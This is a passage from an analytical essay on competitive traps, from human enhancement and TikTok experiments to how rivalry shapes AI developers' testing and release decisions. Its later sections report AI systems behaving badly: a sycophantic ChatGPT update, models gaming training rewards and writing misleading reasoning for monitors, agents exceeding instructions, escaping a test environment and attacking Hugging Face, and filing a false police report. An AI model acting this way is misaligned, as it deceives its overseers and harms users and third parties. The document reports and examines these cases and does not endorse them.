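4. Anyone who refuses enhancement will be further behind still, so each person has good reason to accept it.

Each cohort will therefore enhance itself and then spend most of its life at a disadvantage to younger people. It may be rational for people in each cohort to prefer that nobody could have these enhancements.

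Sparrow thinks people's peak relative to others, which now lasts perhaps 20 to 30 years, could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. Longer lives would make this worse because people would spend more years obsolete. Parents could cause the problem even if they didn't care about competition, because a child they enhanced purely for her own good would still have to compete with younger people later.

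Sparrow's most important premise is that enhancements would improve quickly. If each year's babies had IQs two points higher than the previous year's, a 42-year-old would be 40 points behind a 22-year-old. If the rise were three points a decade, the gap would be six points, which experience might easily make up for. Sparrow accepts that slow progress would be tolerable. Embryo selection is unlikely to produce the faster rise, since even much better scores would add only a few points in total. His argument applies better to gene editing or brain implants, if they ever improve that quickly.

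Julian Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, replies that Sparrow is biased towards present norms. A century ago, when people typically lived to about 50, someone could have warned that those who lived to 80 would make everyone else obsolete, but nobody now thinks we should have stopped at 50. Savulescu says he would be furious to be denied 80 extra years of healthy life because people born later might get 240. He considers it levelling down to withhold a benefit from some people because others will get a larger one, and he would rather reduce envy than prohibit enhancement.

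This reply is convincing about long life, which is worth having whatever age other people reach. It is less convincing about jobs, because a 40-year-old whom no employer wants has lost more than her peace of mind. The historical comparison is also imperfect. Life expectancy rose over several generations, and many of the improvements, such as antibiotics, helped people who were already alive, whereas Sparrow's argument is about rapid improvements that help only those not yet born.

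Another reply, which Bailey borrowed from Allen Buchanan, is that enhancements also benefit other people. A 40-year-old with outdated enhancements might earn less than a younger rival but live longer because that rival discovered a cancer drug. Sparrow concedes that such benefits could leave people materially better off, but he doubts that they would feel better off. This is because he thinks people in rich countries care at least as much about their relative position as about their absolute wealth, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute the evidence on income and happiness. He also suggests that people with very different generations of enhancement might find it hard to work together, which would reduce the shared benefits.

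Sparrow therefore wants to judge enhancements case by case, and he doesn't argue for banning any particular one. But he thinks a majority could be justified in restricting everyone's access. Bailey would object that this lets voters override a minority. Sparrow answers that the same person may want an enhancement if it is available but prefer that it weren't available. Being free to choose doesn't help her, because she can't choose by herself to live in a world without it.

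### Whose choice is it?

In *In Service to Others*, Hugh Desmond questions how far such choices are a person's own. He imagines a drug that lets people blink abnormally fast. No company is trying to develop one, because nobody would gain from it. People tend to argue about enhancements that could raise their social status, and psychologists find the desire for status across cultures, ages and personalities.

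His clearest example is height. American regulators allow doctors to give growth hormone to children in about the shortest 1 percent, even those without a hormone deficiency. Some parents want the treatment because they fear that a short child will be bullied and later miss out on promotions. Nobody forces them, but most would presumably decide differently if other people treated short children better. Making some children taller also makes the others relatively shorter.

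Desmond concludes that the libertarian rule, which permits any enhancement that doesn't harm others, is incomplete. It treats the parents' decision as simply what they want, when they are partly responding to how others behave. Changing that behaviour might be better than changing the child. But status also influences which clothes people buy and which universities they attend, and few of us would let the state overrule those choices. Desmond's argument is a reason not to treat consent as proof that a product has made people better off, but it doesn't show that somebody else should decide for them.

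Desmond doesn't object to all competition for status. A surgeon may win prestige by becoming better at saving lives, which also benefits her patients. He would therefore judge enhancements by whether they help people serve others, and he would encourage this through education and professional ethics instead of bans. That may work for surgeons, because they already have a professional code. It offers less to the parents of a short boy, because their son would be at a disadvantage if they held back while other families kept enhancing their children.

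### Paying everyone to leave TikTok

These arguments rely mostly on imagined cases. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested the idea on two existing products, TikTok and Instagram. Their main results come from American college students surveyed in the summer of 2023, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers first asked each student how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would draw an offer, and a selected student would receive it only if it was at least as much as she had asked for. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would leave for $50 but asked for $90 would miss out if the computer offered $70.

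The researchers then described a mass deactivation that they would carry out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked each student how much they would need to be paid to leave if all the other participants had been asked to do the same.

Finally, the researchers asked each student to choose whether all the participants, including her, would leave the app or stay on it. The researchers would compensate the others. If she preferred that everyone leave, they offered her a randomly chosen sum to keep things as they were, then raised or lowered the offer depending on her answers. A student who turned down $20 was giving up that money to get everyone off the app. She couldn't stay on alone, because the researchers would end the deactivation for everyone if she went back.

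| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed once others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount given up so that everyone leaves | $24 | $6 |
| Share who preferred that everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

The usual measure of TikTok's value compares using it with being left out while everyone else uses it. By that measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user. Compared with nobody on campus having it, however, TikTok makes the average user $24 worse off. Together, the two figures imply that being left out is about $79 worse than nobody having it. Similarly, students who didn't use TikTok were willing to give up $65 on average to get the others off it.

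The $39 in the middle row suggests that the average user would still want to stay if the other students left. A promise to leave together probably wouldn't be enough, so this looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination problem. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may like being among the few who still have access.

To check whether students disliked technology companies or had misunderstood the questions, the researchers ran the same test on 272 users of map apps. These users wanted to keep the apps even when the choice applied to everyone, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without the apps.

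### How far to trust the experiment

No mass deactivation took place. The company that recruited the students had signed up about 7 percent of undergraduates at their colleges, far short of the two-thirds target. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching the target at 45 percent on average, so they probably took the choice seriously. But they were predicting how they would feel in a situation they had never experienced. The researchers admit that their wording may have come close to deception.

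Also, only 57 percent of the students who used TikTok and 46 percent of those who used Instagram agreed to take part, and the others may value the apps more. Among Instagram users, 57 percent of those who took part said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 39 percent of those who refused, which is still a large share.

The payment choices give stronger evidence of a trap for TikTok than for Instagram, whose median user would have needed about $10 to accept everyone leaving. But when asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users preferred a world without the app, a smaller share than for Instagram. I put more weight on the finding that many users feel trapped than on any exact dollar figure.

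Australia's attempt to get young people to leave social media together has gone badly. The country banned children under 16 from having accounts, and about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied at first, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), teenagers said that two in three of their peers would have to comply before they did, and compliance fell to about 5 percent within two months. This doesn't show that teenagers would have been unhappy if everyone had left, since almost everyone stayed.

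Companies can also make these traps worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that a platform can gain users by making non-users worse off, and give the example of TikTok, which hides comments from people without accounts. Competition doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a rival can win users in the same way. Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, which they disclose.

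### Would the same test work for AI or enhancements?

Nobody seems to have asked people what they would pay to give up AI assistants together, so any answer about AI has to be inferred. The method should be easy to apply, because people can stop using an assistant for a month and start again. Researchers could ask the students at one university, or the staff of one firm, how much money they would need to give up AI if others kept using it, and how much if everyone there gave it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate of $172 billion a year is based only on people's answers about giving it up themselves. If people value AI partly because it keeps them from falling behind other users, that figure overstates how much they gain from its existence.

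There is already some evidence of this in education. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average was about $11, or more than 60 percent, higher at 80 percent than at 20 percent. Some parents also read about an experiment in which students who had learned with AI later did almost 20 percent worse on a test without it. Reading about it hardly changed what they would pay, but it raised the share who would prefer that no student could use AI, from 44 to 57 percent.

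Fear of falling behind is a plausible explanation. Parents might instead have taken other families' use as a sign that AI was good, but in a later experiment, telling parents that more teenagers used it didn't significantly improve their opinion of its quality. The study is still weaker evidence of a trap than the TikTok experiment, because parents could say they would prefer a ban without giving anything up.

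I expect a mixed result for AI assistants in general. A person who asks one to explain a medical letter benefits regardless of what other people do, as a map user does. But a job applicant who uses one to polish a cover letter may benefit only until the other applicants do the same.

The method would be much harder to use for permanent enhancements. Parents can't suspend a genetic enhancement for four weeks, and the child who will live with it can't take part. Existing surveys mostly ask what people would do individually. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes an American survey in which 38 percent said they would be more likely than not to screen for educational attainment if they were already having IVF and screening was free and safe. Researchers could at least ask how people's answers would change if most other parents screened. A better test might use something reversible,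 such as stimulants that students take before exams.

### Which technologies are traps?

A product creates a trap only if people who don't use it lose when others do, and that loss outweighs the product's other benefits. Vaccines against infectious diseases have the opposite effect, because each vaccinated person makes others less likely to catch the disease. Suppose a vaccination costs $40, is worth $30 to the person who gets it and saves other people $25. Nobody will buy it, although everyone would be $15 better off if they all did. People therefore buy too few vaccinations, whereas they buy too many purely positional goods.

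| Technology | Effect on non-users when others adopt it | Is it a trap? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | They are less likely to catch the disease | No |
| Map apps | Little effect | No |
| Screening embryos for disease | Little effect in most cases | Probably not |
| Growth hormone for healthy short children | They become relatively shorter | Probably |
| TikTok and Instagram | They miss out socially | For many students |
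| AI for homework | They may fall behind in class | Possibly |
| Higher intelligence | They face stronger rivals but gain from others' ideas | It depends on how people use it |

Intelligence is the hardest case, and the most important to the dispute over enhancement. A cleverer medical researcher may find a treatment that helps millions of people who never bought an enhancement, but a cleverer lawyer may mainly win cases that another lawyer would otherwise have won. The other side then has a reason to hire someone just as clever.

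## How has competition changed the way AI developers test and release models?

Most of the evidence on racing so far comes from equations or from other industries. But AI developers have competed for users since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so we can compare four years of their behaviour with what optimists and pessimists expected. Their record is harder to judge than the biologists' because no archive scores the safety of each model and companies keep many test results private. The best evidence comes from a few episodes in which a company or its staff explained a decision.

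### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI argues that releasing models early can make AI safer. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successive models to the public so that developers and society learn from how they are used. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. For example, a school that saw chatbots write mediocre essays in 2022 had some time to change its exams before the chatbots could write excellent ones.

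In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little from current models about the dangerous ones to come, and should practise by treating even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator announced in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers can study how people use and misuse each one to learn how to make the next one safe.

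This resembles Bailey's case for trial and error, and like that case it works only if mistakes are small, visible and reversible. OpenAI partly accepts this condition. It writes that a future model's risks could outweigh its benefits, in which case the company might offer the model only to trusted users, or release tools the model has made instead of the model itself.

In a cybersecurity plan from April 2026, OpenAI said that a few American laboratories are unlikely to keep advanced capabilities to themselves for long, because techniques spread and competitors catch up. If attackers will soon have a capability anyway, the people who defend computer networks need it first. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but not for giving everyone access at the same time.

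The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, rejects the approach for the most powerful systems. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. Nobody could learn from that mistake. The objection is decisive if the danger is as large as MIRI thinks, but it hardly applies to a chatbot that gives bad advice.

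Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). He thought its new position favoured release unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, whereas caution had been part of iterative deployment from the start. He had worked on GPT-2 and considered its release an early example, because OpenAI published larger and larger versions over nine months and reported what it learned.

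Iterative deployment also needs enough time between releases. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and researchers take a year to find out how one model affects teenagers. By then the company has released four more, and the results describe a product that few people still use. OpenAI's argument includes no minimum interval, and competition gives every developer a reason to shorten the time between releases.

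### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

Google had shown LaMDA, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, in 2021 but let few people try it, partly because it feared wrong answers would damage its reputation. ChatGPT's success led Google's managers to declare a "code red". In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its ethics reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February.

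Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Ten days later the company limited conversations to five questions because the chatbot had become erratic and sometimes hostile in longer ones.

The reported presentation is good evidence that competition changed a company's release standards, because it directly links the two, but it doesn't show that the change was bad for the public. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, so it had the reason Arrow gave for a monopolist to hold back an invention that might replace its own product. An optimist can fairly say that a rival forced Google to share something useful and that the early errors did little harm.

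Some developers delayed releasing models they had already built. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after months of testing. According to its safety document for GPT-4, OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might speed up other developers. They expected a further six-month delay to reduce that effect, but OpenAI went ahead. Time magazine reported that Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. Anthropic released it in March 2023, after other companies had begun the race.

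In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to the competition. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, where it had once allowed months, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The shorter time doesn't prove that the testing got worse, because automated tests can do more in a day than people can, but automation works best for problems that somebody has already thought to test for.

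### The update that flattered its users

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, showed OpenAI the limits of its tests. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account.

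Developers train a chatbot partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

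The company then checked the new version in several ways:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Experts talking to the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI didn't have one for release decisions |

Despite a few experts' unfavorable impressions, OpenAI released an update that had good scores. It later called this decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

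According to OpenAI's own account, favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts. It is less clear whether competition caused this, since the account doesn't mention a rival or a deadline, and a company without competitors would also like its users to be happy. But a company has a stronger reason to care about users' immediate reactions when they can easily switch to another chatbot. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

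This complicates the claim that a firm profits only by giving buyers something they value. Users in the trial valued the new version, at least in the moment. The new version resembles a credence good, because someone who gets flattering advice about leaving a job may not discover for months that the advice was bad.

The episode supports iterative deployment in one respect, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could reverse it. But the flattery was blatant, and a milder version might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Rare harms are also hard to find in a small trial. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that seriously affected one user in 10,000 would affect 50,000 people. A trial with 20,000 people would include about two such cases.

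Other research suggests that standard tests can miss this kind of fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

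OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user data looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These changes are sensible, and OpenAI made them without being ordered to by a regulator, but only after the public had found the fault. They apply only as long as the company chooses to keep them.

### Listings and a rival's new model

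By 2026, developers also had to consider the stock market. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within about two weeks in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet, and filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

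*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, or more than $1.4 trillion a year. According to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, a combined annual rate of $108 billion. The spending estimate covers many other companies too, but investors clearly expect AI developers to bring in much more revenue than they do now.

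A developer can try to earn it by releasing a better model than its rivals. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Nine days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for developers to improve their models more slowly, and he has since proposed legislation for that purpose. But on 19 September *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter Astra's momentum.

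The story reports signs of this pressure. Astra already had about 13 percent of business spending on AI, compared with about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to data from Ramp, a company that tracks business expenses. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Some potential investors in Anthropic's IPO were reconsidering its position as the leading seller to businesses.

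Investors also expected the lead to keep shifting between companies as each released new models. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies have little reason to rush for a head start that fades quickly. An IPO can make even a brief lead valuable, because the company sells its shares at the price investors will pay that week. Anthropic eventually raised $107 billion, including a private sale of shares. If being behind at the time of sale had lowered the price by 5 percent, the same shares would have raised about $5 billion less.

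According to three people, Anthropic discussed releasing a model in response to a competitor. One person familiar with the matter also said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic declined to comment, and the story contains no evidence that the company shortened or skipped a test. The discussion also does not prove that Amodei was insincere, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down.

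OpenAI seemed to do the opposite. Altman said on 12 September that it would not list its shares in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. That may be true, but the company also had a financial reason to wait. Pejic notes that OpenAI's operating losses in the third quarter were 24 times Anthropic's, and expects a listing would have valued OpenAI below its private target.

### OpenAI's pauses

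OpenAI also slowed its technical work several times in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing of the model and stopped any internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released Astra less than four weeks later. We can't tell how much the extra testing delayed the release, because we don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released it.

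On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training after one of its systems carried out a cyberattack on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The pause included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting its safety rules and restricting its models' access to networks.

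OpenAI announced another pause in training in late September, hours after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. It resumed at the start of October, with its most advanced training cut off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

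These pauses don't fit the simplest race models, in which no company slows down alone. OpenAI stopped twice without an agreement with its rivals or an order from the government. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can slow down alone if the danger is high enough, and OpenAI may have judged that it was. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers and may have feared for its reputation.

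The pauses were probably less disruptive than a real slowdown would have been. The September one lasted less than two weeks, and a company whose systems keep escaping their limits has to repair them anyway. Stopping training doesn't necessarily delay products either. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), an article on the small French news site Le Recul, reported that OpenAI released a new model four days after announcing the September pause. If so, OpenAI's customers may hardly have noticed the pause.

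It is unclear whether competition caused the incidents. OpenAI's later rules suggest that its earlier controls were too weak. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind. OpenAI might have put off that work because it was in a hurry, but it might also have been careful and still failed to foresee what its models would do. These announcements include no statement that OpenAI skipped a precaution to keep up with a rival.

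### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

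According to these sources, the models have become better at gaming the rewards used in training. Some also hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, testing it for six months instead of six days may not be any more reassuring.

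Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This is a fear about the future, and people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But they know the models well, and staff at such companies often own shares that would lose value if releases stopped. By the same account, though, the companies have held back their most powerful models while competing fiercely for customers. This is important evidence against the view that competition always forces a release.

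In their replies, OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic added that it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

However, a company can still gain some competitive benefit from an unreleased model by using it to write code and do research for its successor. Fudenberg and Koh assumed in their model of secrecy that AI becomes dangerous only on release, but unreleased models caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

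Withholding models also removes much of what iterative deployment was supposed to provide. Schools, hospitals and governments can't adapt gradually to the strongest systems, and outside researchers can't find their faults, if those systems stay inside two or three companies. Some people in the industry want companies to sell particular services, in science or mathematics for example, without giving customers the model itself. That would be close to the exception OpenAI described in 2025, but the public would have to rely on the companies' own account of what the models can do.

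### What voluntary promises have achieved

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats the developers' incentives as a market failure. Their reasoning about harms that fall on outsiders or are hard to trace is similar to Shavell's. They add that companies "may" face a trade-off, because one that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. They don't estimate how often this pressure has changed a release.

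Developers have tried to resist the pressure by making promises in advance. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe what a company will do if its models become dangerous in particular ways. A typical promise is to add stronger security and monitoring if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. These promises have had some effect. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help.

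There is much less evidence that the frameworks work in general. Bengio and colleagues point out that most are recent, that little information is public, and that no standard outside audit exists. Unlike the rules for aircraft or nuclear plants, the frameworks typically don't set numerical limits on acceptable risk. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others. The promises may still reduce the danger, but nobody can yet say by how much.

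A framework's effect also depends on who applies it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a "Critical" model it also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, but its top executives can reject that advice. A board committee oversees the executives.

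The framework explicitly allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to check beforehand that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce it publicly. A reasonable argument for this is that a second dangerous model may add little harm once the first is available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI said it would work with other laboratories on shared standards, including for when development should slow or stop. Until such standards exist, the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough also have to worry about losing customers to a rival.

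## Do customers, courts, insurers and company charters keep firms careful?

Fear of losing customers can also make a company more careful, if customers want a safe product and can recognise one. Courts can make a company pay for harm, insurers can charge it more or refuse to cover it, and its charter can require its directors to consider more than profit. None of these needs a regulator to approve products in advance, so anyone who opposes such approval, as More did, has to rely on them.

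### Buyers who pay for a model's mistakes

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a man whose grandmother had just died that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline's rules didn't allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$800. A business that expects to pay for such errors has a reason to reduce them.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examines how competition affects that reason. In his model, one AI provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays fines.

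Suppose extra safety training costs an agency $100,000 and saves it $80,000 in running costs. An agency without rivals would turn it down. An agency with rivals can use its lower running costs to cut prices, and if that wins it $50,000 of profit from them, it will pay for the training. The agencies together lose $20,000, because the $50,000 only moves from one to another. This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

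Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. Suppose the firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, two competing firms would each use 29 percent more safety data than would maximize their combined profit, and five firms would each use 91 percent more than would maximize theirs. But each of the five would use about 20 percent less than each of the two, because a firm with fewer sales gains less from making its product safer.

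The provider may do too little training because it can recover only part of the value to its customers. Suppose it could spend $1 million on training that would save each of five agencies $400,000. The training is worth $2 million to them, but if the provider can recover only 40 percent of that in higher fees, it will receive $800,000 and won't invest. The agencies would share the cost, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has decided how much training to do. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it charges flat subscriptions than when it charges by the token, as OpenAI did for o3 and GPT-5.

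The model covers mistakes such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the agencies pay for their chatbots' errors. If a chatbot helped a user defraud a stranger and nobody traced the fraud to the agency, the agency would have no reason to prevent it.

### Which customers care, and what can they know?

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts that business and government buyers will be more cautious than consumers. A bank whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account has to repay it, and the bank can afford engineers to test the agent first. A person choosing a free chatbot usually can't test it, and other people may bear some of the harm it does. CNAS based its analysis on interviews and market scenarios, so the paper doesn't measure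 how large the difference in caution is.

Caution could also be profitable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that firms should subtract the cost of accidents from AI's benefits. Suppose one firm adopts AI immediately, gains $10 million a year from it and loses $4 million a year to accidents. A rival starts a year later with better precautions and loses only $1 million a year. Both have gained $18 million by the end of the third year, and the rival is ahead from then on. The argument is hypothetical, and many businesses aren't ready to act on it. In a survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

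Buyers need information about the models as well as a reason to care. CNAS recommends making AI companies more transparent, so that customers and investors who want safer products can put pressure on them. Published test results could help a business choose an AI agent to write software or check accounts. But an agent may behave differently in everyday work than in a test, and developers could get their models to do well on the tests without making them more honest elsewhere.

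There is some evidence that consumers reward a company for its principles. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days.

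This is weak evidence about safety. The app is free to download, and the dispute put the company in the news, which can raise downloads by itself. People who downloaded it to support Anthropic were responding to how the government wanted to use the models, and may have known nothing about their reliability. The episode also complicates the claim that government buyers favour caution, because the customer that left was a government department. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

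Customers have no influence over a model that isn't for sale. CNAS warns that companies' internal use of AI is hard for outsiders to see and creates risks that governments will struggle to manage. OpenAI was still testing the models behind its most serious known incident of 2026, so no customer could have rejected them.

### California's case against OpenAI

That incident was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards for its experiments, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped,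 and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

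The case shows how a public lawsuit can address some of the weaknesses in liability that Shavell identified. Hugging Face says the attackers reached only five customer datasets, so the platform's customers would have had little reason to sue. But an attorney general can sue on behalf of everyone a company puts at risk. Boone reports that Bonta considers OpenAI's practices a public nuisance under state law. If a judge agrees, the court could make OpenAI fix its testing before the company does greater harm.

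The fines might matter much less. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its main company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, so it takes in that much in a little over five minutes. If the court instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled, a million violations would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, although it would be hard to calculate the profit from a badly secured test.

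A lawsuit against one developer could also help its rivals, which may be taking similar risks. Four non-profit groups have tried to avoid this by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. An order covering all five companies would come closer to the enforceable rule that firms need in a prisoner's dilemma. But the groups have to win first, and the order wouldn't bind developers outside the court's jurisdiction.

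### A family's case, fifteen months on

Courts have had longer to consider harm to individual users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

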